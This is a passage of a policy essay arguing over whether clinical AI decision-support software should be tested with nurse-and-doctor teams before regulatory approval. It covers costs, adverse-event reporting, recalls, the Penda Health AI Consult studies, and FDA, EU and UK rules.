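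The same formula helps with the objection that hospitals differ. Teams from one hospital share habits and bosses, and in the infant resuscitation study, teams at some sites followed the wrong order more often than teams at others. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1 for teams from the same hospital. Thirty teams from three hospitals then give as much information as about 16 independent teams, while 30 teams from ten hospitals give as much as 25. A company should recruit a few teams from each of many hospitals, even though booking one hospital for a week would be easier.

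### Staff time and money

Published costs for team simulations are scarce, so the figures here are rough estimates. In the illustrative test, a team might need 20 minutes for a briefing, 40 minutes for the four patients and 30 minutes to discuss what happened. Each of the two clinicians would spend an hour and a half, or three hours in total per team. The actor, a facilitator and a technician would add four and a half hours, not counting preparation.

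Mohan and colleagues offered doctors $100 for a 45-minute session and raised this to $150 when too few volunteered. The higher rate equals $200 an hour, which is probably generous for a mixed group of nurses and junior doctors.

| What the company wants to do | Teams | Clinicians' hours | Payments to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a 10% failure at least once, with 79% probability | 15 | 45 | $9,000 |
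| Show that the failure rate is below 10%, allowing no failures | 29 | 87 | $17,400 |
| Show the same, allowing two failures | 61 | 183 | $36,600 |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 25% under pressure | 200 | 600 | $120,000 |
| Show that the tool adds less than 10 points to a 15% failure rate | 316 | 948 | $189,600 |

Rooms, actors, travel and analysis would increase these sums, perhaps several times over. Larger teams would also cost more. *Inter-professional in-situ simulated team and resuscitation training for patient safety* describes hospital simulations in which each scenario involved two or three physicians and two to four nurses.

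Recruiting clinicians may be harder than paying them. Only 45 of the 180 doctors whom Mohan and colleagues invited took part, even though they could do so online at any time. At that rate, a company would have to invite about 230 clinicians to fill 29 two-person teams and 1,600 to fill 200. It would then have to find times when a nurse and a doctor from the same hospital were both free. The hospital training programme with the larger teams took about two years to run 20 scenarios on three units. The emergency department with compulsory training days had places for 40 teams in one year, so using time that hospitals already set aside for training could make recruitment much easier.

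Cost is a weak objection to a test with 15 teams. A company could also learn from such a test that nurses stay silent because they have nothing on the screen to point to. The comparisons with 200 or more teams are a lot to require for a single product, especially one that changes every few months. Tests of other dosing tools could reuse much of the work, including the script, the patient cases, the estimate of *ρ* and the failure rate of teams without software. A public body could pay for that part once and let every company use it.

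## What monitoring after approval can and cannot show

If no company tests a ward tool with teams before approval, its first team test is on real patients, whether or not anybody measures the result. An opponent of a new requirement could accept this and argue that the ward is the right place to look, because the colleagues and consequences there are real. According to Premise 5, however, monitoring would find team problems too late or not at all. This is close to true of the reports and recalls that regulators collect now, but it is overstated for well-designed studies in live care, which can show how colleagues change the use of a tool if somebody records the right things.

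### Adverse event reports

Suppose the nurse who suspects heart failure mentions only the sepsis flag and sets up the drip, and the patient ends up in intensive care. US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain harmful events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A user's mistake can count as a factor in such an event, so this case might qualify.

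But somebody would first have to connect the harm to the software. That is hard with a single false flag because, as Babic and colleagues point out, one wrong prediction can't establish a malfunction. If software estimates that patients have an 80% chance of having a disease, one in five of them should turn out not to have it. The hospital might well attribute the harm to the doctor's judgement. The nurse knows more, but to report it she would have to tell her employer that she had doubts and kept quiet. Whatever stopped her from challenging the doctor could easily stop her from reporting what she knows.

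If the hospital did file a report, little on the form would prompt anyone to mention her doubt. The required items include the reporter's occupation and codes for the type of problem, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An older copy of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21*, also lists the type of person operating the device and a description of the event. None of these items requires the reporter to say who else was present or whether anyone disagreed. A conscientious reporter could mention an argument at the bedside in the description, which should cover "any environmental conditions that may have influenced the event".

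Many reports omit even basic facts. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. The database doesn't record how often each product is used, and the makers of those devices may simply be diligent about reporting, so the counts can't show which devices are the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues also describe a tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, a problem the regulator never hears about because nobody has a reason to report it.

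Reports suggest that problems with how people use AI devices deserve attention. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 US reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. Only 18 reports (7%) concerned how people used a device, but ten of those (56%) described harm to a patient. The other 248 concerned the device itself, mostly faults in capturing data, and 33 of them (13%) described harm. Reports of use problems were therefore about four times as likely to describe harm.

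That ratio probably exaggerates the danger. Manufacturers have to report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but a clinician who misreads a screen and then corrects the mistake has little reason to tell anyone, so use problems that caused no harm are probably missing from the database. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and hospitals and other facilities filed only 11.

The 18 use problems also provide little information about clinical teams. Six involved people who had bought their own heart monitors, five of whom got a normal reading while having a heart attack. In one case with a second check, someone planning radiotherapy on a small laptop apparently moved the target area with an accidental click, and the review of the plan didn't catch it. The account doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the change or noticed something odd and let it pass.

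### Recalls

A recall means somebody has already decided a product needs correcting or removing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

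The 43% figure is the share of recall events that happened in a device's first year, not the share of devices recalled. One device can have several recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices got through the first year without a recall, so about one in 30 didn't. Timing also inflates the 43%, because a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by 2024. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025), a trade news outlet, that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

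Many faults came to light fairly quickly, which gives some support to monitoring, but they were mostly faults that a machine can have on its own. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. The remaining categories were physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes made after sale. Faults were also not always resolved soon after they were found. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

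Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is weak evidence that better testing before approval prevents problems later. Some companies may have validated a device without saying so in the public summary, and recall was even more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded (odds ratio 5.9). Among recalled devices, those tested in a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recalls and those tested only on existing data averaged 1.9, so there is no sign here that the more realistic kind of test made a difference.

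Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later studied use problems directly in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024, and combined US reports with European field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem had about 3.3 times the risk of recall at any given time, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71. The data also don't show that the usage problems led to the recalls.

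### The rollout of AI Consult in Nairobi

Reports and recalls begin with something that went wrong, but a close study of a tool in ordinary use can also pick up things that nobody would think to report. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a study, which Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran with OpenAI in early 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

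The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check a patient's record while a clinical officer was filling it in. (Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and they provide most primary care in Kenya.) The tool showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer had to acknowledge the pop-up but could leave the plan unchanged. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", assessing every visit without showing anyone the result.

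At the start of Penda's launch, 35% to 40% of visits by officers with the tool ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure was about the same for officers who couldn't see the alerts, so the tool was changing very little. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally of high quality. Without the comparison from shadow mode, Penda might have thought the launch was going well, because most visits ended without an unresolved red alert.

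Penda then changed how it presented the tool to staff. It chose high-performing officers at each clinic to coach their colleagues as "peer champions", and had branch managers explain why the tool mattered. It also told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. In the first month, officers with the tool had made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could have been chance. Over the next seven weeks they made 12.7% fewer (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%).

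Colleagues probably contributed to the improvement, but the study can't show how much, because Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the alerts and adjusted the instructions that determined when the tool raised one. The improvement itself is also uncertain, because a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between 4.3% and 12.7%.

The ranking is an example of how a workplace can create pressure that the software's maker never planned. At Penda it pushed officers towards advice that was mostly sound, but it would have pushed them towards bad advice too, because an unresolved red alert counted against an officer whatever the reason. One officer complained that the tool gave a red rating for prescribing an injection even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An officer in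 that position had to accept a worse score to give the right treatment.

### The randomised trial that followed

The main measure in a second study at Penda, from April to July 2025, was patients' recovery. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

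Officers with the tool did write better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their treatment plans appropriate. This makes the reduction in errors in the first study harder to interpret, because the physicians who counted those errors saw only what officers had written, and a tool that prompts for fuller notes can make care look better than it is. But the tool may also have had a small real benefit that a trial with 9,691 patients couldn't detect.

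The trial also shows how clinicians treat AI advice when they have no added incentive to follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that carried red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their decision justified in only 284. The more common failure was therefore disregarding good advice, which is another reason to include sound recommendations in a team test.

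### The case for relying on live evidence

Penda's experience supports a strong argument for leaving team problems to live studies. The officers were treating real patients alongside real colleagues, and their managers could see what they did with each alert. No simulation can reproduce those conditions. Penda's staff had tested the tool extensively before launch, but they discovered how slow it became with many users only by watching officers at work.

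A team test before launch would have missed the ranking as well, because Penda hadn't introduced it yet. Such a test measures how people use a tool that is new to them, and at Penda their use changed within weeks. The software changes too. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. A result from before approval can go out of date when the product or the staff change, and only continued monitoring will pick up both kinds of change.

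Live studies can protect patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) describe a test in two Nigerian outpatient clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, saw a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, which made bad advice less likely to cause harm. The physicians also rated the drafts and revisions without knowing which was which, so each revision could be compared with its own draft.

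A hospital could adapt this design to a ward. On a random sample of cases, the nurse and both doctors would each privately record what they would do, first on seeing the software's advice and again after discussing it. The hospital could then estimate both rates in the two-clinician model, *p* from the first answers and *q* from what happened when those answers differed. The design's main weakness is that people may defend an opinion more firmly once they have written it down. Recording answers would also take time on each sampled case, so a busy ward might manage it for only a few weeks a year.

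### What live studies miss

Researchers studying live care have to wait for the software to make mistakes. At the trial's rate of 42 bad outputs per 1,000, experts would have to read about 4,800 alerts to find the roughly 200 bad ones needed to measure the effect of pressure from a colleague. A large clinic network produces enough alerts for this, though reading them would be expensive. Researchers would also need a record of which decisions involved that pressure, which is harder to get, and neither Nairobi study reports having one.

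Both studies also excluded many of the visits that involved more than one clinician. Korom and colleagues left out 1,166 visits in which a patient saw officers from both groups, mostly because of a handover at the end of a shift. Agweyu and colleagues left out 306 such patients and another 254 who saw several officers from the same group. This was reasonable, since they were testing whether the tool helped the officer who had it. But at a handover, one clinician inherits a plan that a colleague made with or without the AI, and a doubt could easily go unspoken.

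The comparison between groups also becomes less clear when clinicians who have the tool talk to colleagues who don't. One officer at Penda said that the improvement in notes had "had a ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't fully prevent such exchanges, and these would make the tool look less effective than it is. Researchers could avoid most of this by giving the tool to some whole clinics and not to others, but they would then need many more clinics, because staff at the same clinic tend to behave alike.

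Ordinary monitoring usually has more serious limitations than these studies. A hospital that switches a tool on for everyone has no shadow group, so it can't tell whether its staff would have resolved just as many alerts without seeing them. Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. Penda checked 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe output in the 99 it could assess, but that result is compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 3%.

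Staff reports pick up very little of what goes wrong, so a regulator who saw only those reports would have a very incomplete picture. Anyone working at Penda can report a safety concern, but the system recorded only 12 during the first study, which covered almost 40,000 visits. The published results imply that, among the visits reviewers checked, they found a treatment error in about 57% of those without the tool and 49% of those with it. Most of these errors presumably did no serious harm, and two reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained one.

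One of those reports concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first month of the rollout. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because red alerts weren't reliably visible then and the software didn't yet track who had acknowledged them. Penda's monitoring worked as intended, and staff found and fixed the fault within weeks, but patients were already relying on the clinic during that time.

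Weeks is also fast for the industry. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Rare harms can take even longer to appear. When Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial, they found they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions. A simulation with 15 teams can't measure a difference in deaths, but it can show that nurses keep quiet about a misleading flag, and it can do so before the flag affects any patient's treatment.

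### The FDA's request for comment

The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better ways to measure AI devices in use. On 30 September 2025 it asked companies, hospitals and others how they do this, building on what it calls "robust real-world evaluation strategies" from a November 2024 advisory committee meeting. According to Mondaq (2025), a legal news site, the topics included performance metrics, data sources, triggers for reassessing a device and human-AI interaction. Human-AI interaction is broad enough to cover a junior doctor who defers to a senior one, but teams are not listed.

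The request closed on 1 December 2025 and was not meant to set new expectations for companies. The discussion paper on generative AI followed in August 2026. When the agency finishes its main guidance on AI devices, it could ask companies to record, for a sample of cases, who saw the software's advice, who disagreed with it and what the team did. Companies already log alerts and responses, so much of the extra work would fall on clinicians, who would have to admit to doubts they hadn't voiced at the bedside. They would be more likely to do so if their managers couldn't see the answers.

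## Which products should need a team test, and who could require it

A regulator can require a team test only for software it has legal authority over. In the United States, that excludes much clinical decision support software, possibly including the dosing tool in the blood-thinner case. European law covers more of this software, but the EU has postponed some of its AI rules and is rewriting its device law.

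### Decision support outside US device law

In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
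3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published its current reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

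The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. It still fails the third criterion, because the FDA treats one specific output as a directive. But the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

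The fourth criterion keeps software for urgent decisions under FDA review. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. So software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few routine facts can avoid FDA review, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. At a public meeting in March, FDA staff confirmed that sepsis alarms remain devices, but added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion (transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical".

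The dosing tool in the blood-thinner case could well avoid FDA review. It uses facts like the patient's weight and kidney results, which count as ordinary medical information, and a doctor setting a routine dose usually has time to look at the reasons for it. If the maker argues that only one dose is appropriate and shows how the software chose it, the FDA might choose not to regulate the tool, and then no approval test would apply, with or without teams. The FDA would probably treat a tool for emergencies differently, since it counts software that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning as a device.

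In the blood-thinner case, the junior doctor reviews the advice independently, as the fourth criterion is meant to allow, and sees that the dose is too high. If the doctor then keeps quiet, the patient still gets the dose. The criterion covers whether a professional can review the advice, but like a single-user test, it doesn't cover whether anyone acts on that review. The FDA warns that some companies may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. When asked at the March meeting what evidence would be enough, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information if it doubted a product's status. Deoras also said that software built on a large language model can qualify for the exclusion.

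Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects to the FDA's reasoning about urgency on the grounds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the agency still cites only one aerospace paper from 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair. There is now much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, such as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors, but that trial didn't vary the time pressure. When Mastrianni and colleagues gave trauma staff 30 seconds to decide, the staff still did better with AI recommendations than without them. Their experiment doesn't refute the FDA, because nobody in it had more time, but it does suggest that urgency alone is a poor reason to assume a tool will do harm.

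Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, the day after it issued the new guidance. The 2017 guidance was the American edition of a text by the IMDRF. It advised companies to show that the software's output is linked to the disease, that the software computes the output correctly, and that using the output achieves its purpose in clinical care. The last point is a reasonable basis for asking for realistic tests. The guidance wasn't binding, so its withdrawal probably changes less than it seems to. The document that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the IMDRF text among the agency's existing policies.

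The US health secretary can bring excluded software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Doing so takes a formal order, issued after a comment period. The order would need evidence of that risk, but makers of excluded software don't have to report harm to the FDA.

### European and British rules

EU law has no exclusion quite like the American one. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class, so a notified body has to examine it, and the dosing tool would need a certificate. The EU's device regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors caused by the environment where people use a device. If the European Commission wanted team tests for certain products, it could adopt "common specifications", technical rules that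 a company must follow unless it can justify an equally safe alternative.

The AI Act will add duties such as human oversight for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. An amendment that the EU published on 24 July 2026 delayed the start by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a type of product lawfully on sale before then can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament had wanted to regulate all AI in products such as medical devices mainly through the laws for each sector, but the final text does this only for machinery. The delay matters little for team testing, because one overseer is enough to satisfy the Act's article on human oversight.

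The device regulation is also under revision. In December 2025 the Commission proposed looser classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year renewals of certificates (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the proposal would also make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to the Spanish news site Redacción Médica (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

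On 8 December the member states' governments adopted their own negotiating position. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, responded the same day in *Medizinprodukte*, warning of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, which is a reason to discount its warning somewhat. But the classification rules matter for team tests. If a tool drops into the lowest risk class, its maker can put a CE mark on it without a notified body and doesn't have to show anyone outside the company how it tested the tool.

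Great Britain's rules are also changing. In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a "sandbox" in which the agency works with the makers of a few AI products to find out where existing rules don't fit. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. Neither body can require companies to run team tests, but the Airlock would be a good place to try one. The MHRA could have teams work through the same scripted case with several dosing tools and see whether they handle bad advice better with some tools than with others, as premise 3 predicts. The EU could do the same, since every member state must have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027.

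### Researchers' proposals for realistic testing

Several researchers have argued for testing decision support in conditions closer to clinical work, though mostly as advice to other researchers. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticise studies that measure only whether clinicians trust the AI, whether they accept its output and how well they do at the AI's own task. They give four reasons:

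- Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, which a choice between accepting and rejecting it can't record.
- A study may give the AI a role it won't have at work. Advice that clinicians consider carefully in an experiment is useless on a ward if it appears after they have entered the order.
- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient.
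- Clinicians find uses that nobody planned, such as using the AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest simulating interactions within care teams as one way to measure how AI supports communication. Their last reason is the most relevant to approval, because someone tested alone has no colleague to persuade. It also suggests that team tests could show benefits as well as dangers. But they don't expect results from one role to carry over to another, and they want measures that suit each role. This makes sense for research but is inconvenient for a regulator, who needs a common measure to compare products.

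Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, after their own experiment fell short. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from a rapid series of photographs, with help from an AI. "We don't actually work this way", one senior clinician told the researchers, explaining that they would normally consider factors such as the patient's age, smoking and braces. Turchi and colleagues now recommend richer cases, studies that follow clinicians over time, and attention to the social dynamics of healthcare teams.

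To discourage overreliance, they built a version of the screen that revealed the AI's information in stages. But the AI's average influence rose from 0.10 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. With ten participants, this could be chance. Still, a company that adds the kidney result next to a dose, or asks doctors for their own view first, shouldn't assume the change works without testing it.

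### Five policy options

A team test for every product is only one way to turn the argument into policy. The table compares it with four others.

| Option | Who pays | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team test for every decision support device | Companies | Team problems in any regulated product, including ones nobody expected | Software outside device law |
| A team test only where the risk analysis relies on a colleague to catch errors, or where decisions are urgent and shared | Companies that make those products | Silence and deference where they could do the most harm | Pressure from colleagues in slower decisions, unless the company relies on a colleague's check |
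| Conditional approval with a small supervised live study | Companies, with hospitals providing staff time | The effects of real hierarchies, interruptions and handovers | Reactions to unsafe advice that rarely comes up |
| Testing by each hospital | Hospitals | Local habits, and problems with unregulated software | Problems in hospitals that can't afford to test |
| A label describing the test conditions | Companies, at very little cost | Nothing directly, but it would tell buyers what nobody has tested | Any danger that the company hasn't looked for |

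Testing every device in teams would be simple to administer but wasteful. With 15 teams for each product, 100 products would need 1,500 teams and 4,500 hours of clinicians' time. Many of those products would be aids for radiologists who read scans alone. US law also directs the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its question, so the agency would struggle to defend a team test for a product that only one person uses.

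A narrower rule would fit better with what companies already have to do. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a company to verify that its safeguards are effective. If the risk analysis for a dosing tool assumes that a nurse will notice a wrong dose, the nurse is a safeguard, and the company should have to show that nurses both notice and speak up. If prescribers accept 17% of unsafe doses and colleagues stop nine out of ten of those, as the company expects, 1.7% of unsafe doses reach the patient. If colleagues stop only half, 8.5% do.

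A company could avoid this rule by leaving colleagues out of its risk analysis. It would then have to show that the risk is acceptable even if no colleague ever catches a mistake, which is a demanding standard. The loophole is more serious when a colleague adds to the risk, for example when a senior doctor talks a junior one out of a justified doubt. That is the reason to include urgent, shared decisions as well.

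The FDA already has to judge whether decisions are time-critical to apply the fourth criterion, though it would need a clearer definition. It could treat a decision as shared if the person who first sees the output normally needs someone else to agree or to act. A sepsis flag would count as both urgent and shared. Choosing a routine dose of a blood thinner is a shared decision but not an urgent one, so a dosing tool would need a team test only if its maker relied on a colleague's check and the tool counted as a device. Some people will think this exempts too many tools. A regulator could drop the urgency requirement and cover every shared decision that could cause serious harm, but that would require many more tests.

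The FDA could impose such a rule by setting conditions for a whole category of device, as it did for sepsis software. The conditions could require the human factors assessment to include a nurse and a doctor working on the same patient. They should also require companies to submit the results to the agency, or a company might argue at decision point D that it needn't. Without such conditions, the FDA would be in a weaker position to require a team test for a 510(k) product, because the older product used for comparison probably never had one.

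### A supervised live study

Under conditional approval, a company could sell its product if it first ran a small study on real patients, with a supervisor ready to step in. In the EU, a notified body can already require specific follow-up studies when it issues a certificate. The FDA has narrower powers over products that come through the 510(k) route, but it can order studies of certain devices whose failure would probably have serious consequences.

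DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting studies of this kind. It covers the stage between tests on stored data and a large trial, when clinicians first use a tool on a small number of real patients. Its checklist has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers should describe, among other things, who the users were, how they learned to use the tool, where it fitted into their workflow, how far they followed its advice, what errors occurred and what the study found about human factors. This is a good start for a regulator, but it only covers reporting, so a company can follow it perfectly and still run a weak study. It also doesn't specifically cover how colleagues settled their disagreements, so a regulator interested in teams would have to add that.

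Such a study would capture things that no script includes, like the ranking of officers at Penda's clinics, but it would measure the response to unsafe advice poorly. If it covered 200 recommendations and 4.2% were unsafe, the share that experts found among AI Consult's outputs with red alerts, there would be only about eight unsafe recommendations. In the two-clinician model, if each clinician accepts unsafe advice 17% of the time, the pair would disagree on only two of the eight, far too few to estimate who usually prevails. The study would also need a supervisor to protect the patients, but a junior doctor may find it easier to object with an extra senior person in the room, and that person will leave when the study ends.

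For these reasons, a live study works better as a supplement to a simulated team test than as a replacement. Researchers can present the dangerous dose to every team in a simulation, and use a live study to check whether conversations on a ward resemble the simulated ones.

### Hospital testing and labels

Leaving the test to hospitals has advantages. A hospital can include its own senior doctors and change things that the company can't, such as who receives a sepsis flag first. It can also test software that the FDA doesn't regulate. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to assign suitable people to oversee medical AI.

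But a small hospital may have no simulation room and too few staff to spare. And if 100 hospitals each tested the same product with 15 teams, they would use 1,500 teams to find many of the same interface faults, which only the company could fix. Fewer teams would be needed if the company looked for those faults once, before approval, and each hospital then rehearsed with two or three teams. Such a small rehearsal couldn't measure anything reliably, but it might reveal that nobody on the night shift knows who should respond to the flag.

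A label could be a single sentence, such as "Tested with 15 nurses and 15 doctors, each working alone." For excluded software, the FDA already recommends describing validation studies so that clinicians can judge the software's limits, including for untested patient groups, and a sentence about teams would fit there. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information, and a nurse on a night shift won't read about test conditions. The people who buy a hospital's software might, and they could ask the company why it tested everyone alone. A label is worth having for that reason, but it would protect patients only if buyers cared about the answer.

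### The case against a requirement

The most common objection to new rules is delay. According to its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the trade association MedTech Europe argued that adding the AI Act's duties to device law increases administrative work and may slow patients' access to new technology, without raising standards. An opponent could say the same about team tests. If a tool would save ten lives a month, three months of extra testing would lead to thirty deaths, and nobody would ever identify those patients.

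The objection about delay would be decisive if companies could show that waiting harms patients, but they rarely can, because so few AI devices have been evaluated on patient outcomes. A small team test also needn't take long. Fifteen sessions of an hour and a half take 22.5 hours in a simulation room. Recruiting the clinicians would probably cause most of the delay, and a company could do that while it prepared the rest of its application. The objection is much stronger against the larger comparisons.

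Requiring a team test could also lead companies to redesign their products to fit the four criteria and so avoid FDA review altogether, for instance by replacing an alarm with a list of options. Sometimes the new version would be safer, since a list gives a doubter alternatives to point to, but the FDA would see no evidence about it. Gonzalez and Newberger, who are broadly sympathetic to lighter regulation of low-risk software, already worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that reach clinicians without proper validation. The more an approval test costs, the more attractive it becomes to avoid review, which is another reason to keep the test small.

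Opponents also point out that regulators approve products, not hospitals. If a team fails because a surgeon bullies trainees, it seems unfair to blame the software. There is considerable evidence for this objection. In the simulated operation, the surgeon's manner alone determined whether most students questioned a wrong instruction. Turchi and colleagues quote research finding that people's trust in AI is "strongly influenced by other human actors, more than the system's features". If that holds on wards, most of the difference between good and bad teams has nothing to do with the product.

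However, regulators already consider how people use a product, and a test with a fixed script doesn't measure a hospital's culture. Every product is tested with the same scripted senior doctor, so if teams reject a bad dose more often with one product than with another, by more than chance would explain, the difference is likely due to the products. Nobody has yet run that comparison with planted bad advice. Until somebody does, the objection is a good reason not to fail a product for its team results alone, but regulators should still consider those results.

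Others would rather spend the money on teaching staff to speak up. Training helps with more problems than any product test, because a nurse who learns to challenge a doctor can do so over a wrong drug or a wrong patient as well as over wrong AI advice. But the courses tested so far have had mixed results, and even a very good one can't add a kidney result that the product leaves off the screen. Also, because hospitals train staff while companies design products, money that a company saves on testing won't necessarily go to training.

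The remaining objection is that a team test would unfairly hold teams with AI to a higher standard than teams without it. Nobody tests whether a ward team without software can resist a senior doctor who proposes a dangerous dose, and the infant resuscitation study suggests that many teams don't. The higher standard could keep a tool off the market even though patients would be safer with it. This is a valid objection to a fixed pass mark, unless the regulator first measures how often teams fail without the product.

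This argument is much weaker against a test with 15 teams and no pass mark. The company would report each way a team went wrong, whether the design contributed, and what the company changed. The FDA treats use errors by individuals in much the same way, and doesn't first ask how many mistakes nurses make without the device. If four teams gave the wrong dose because the screen didn't show the kidney result, the company should add the result, even if teams without the software would have done no better.
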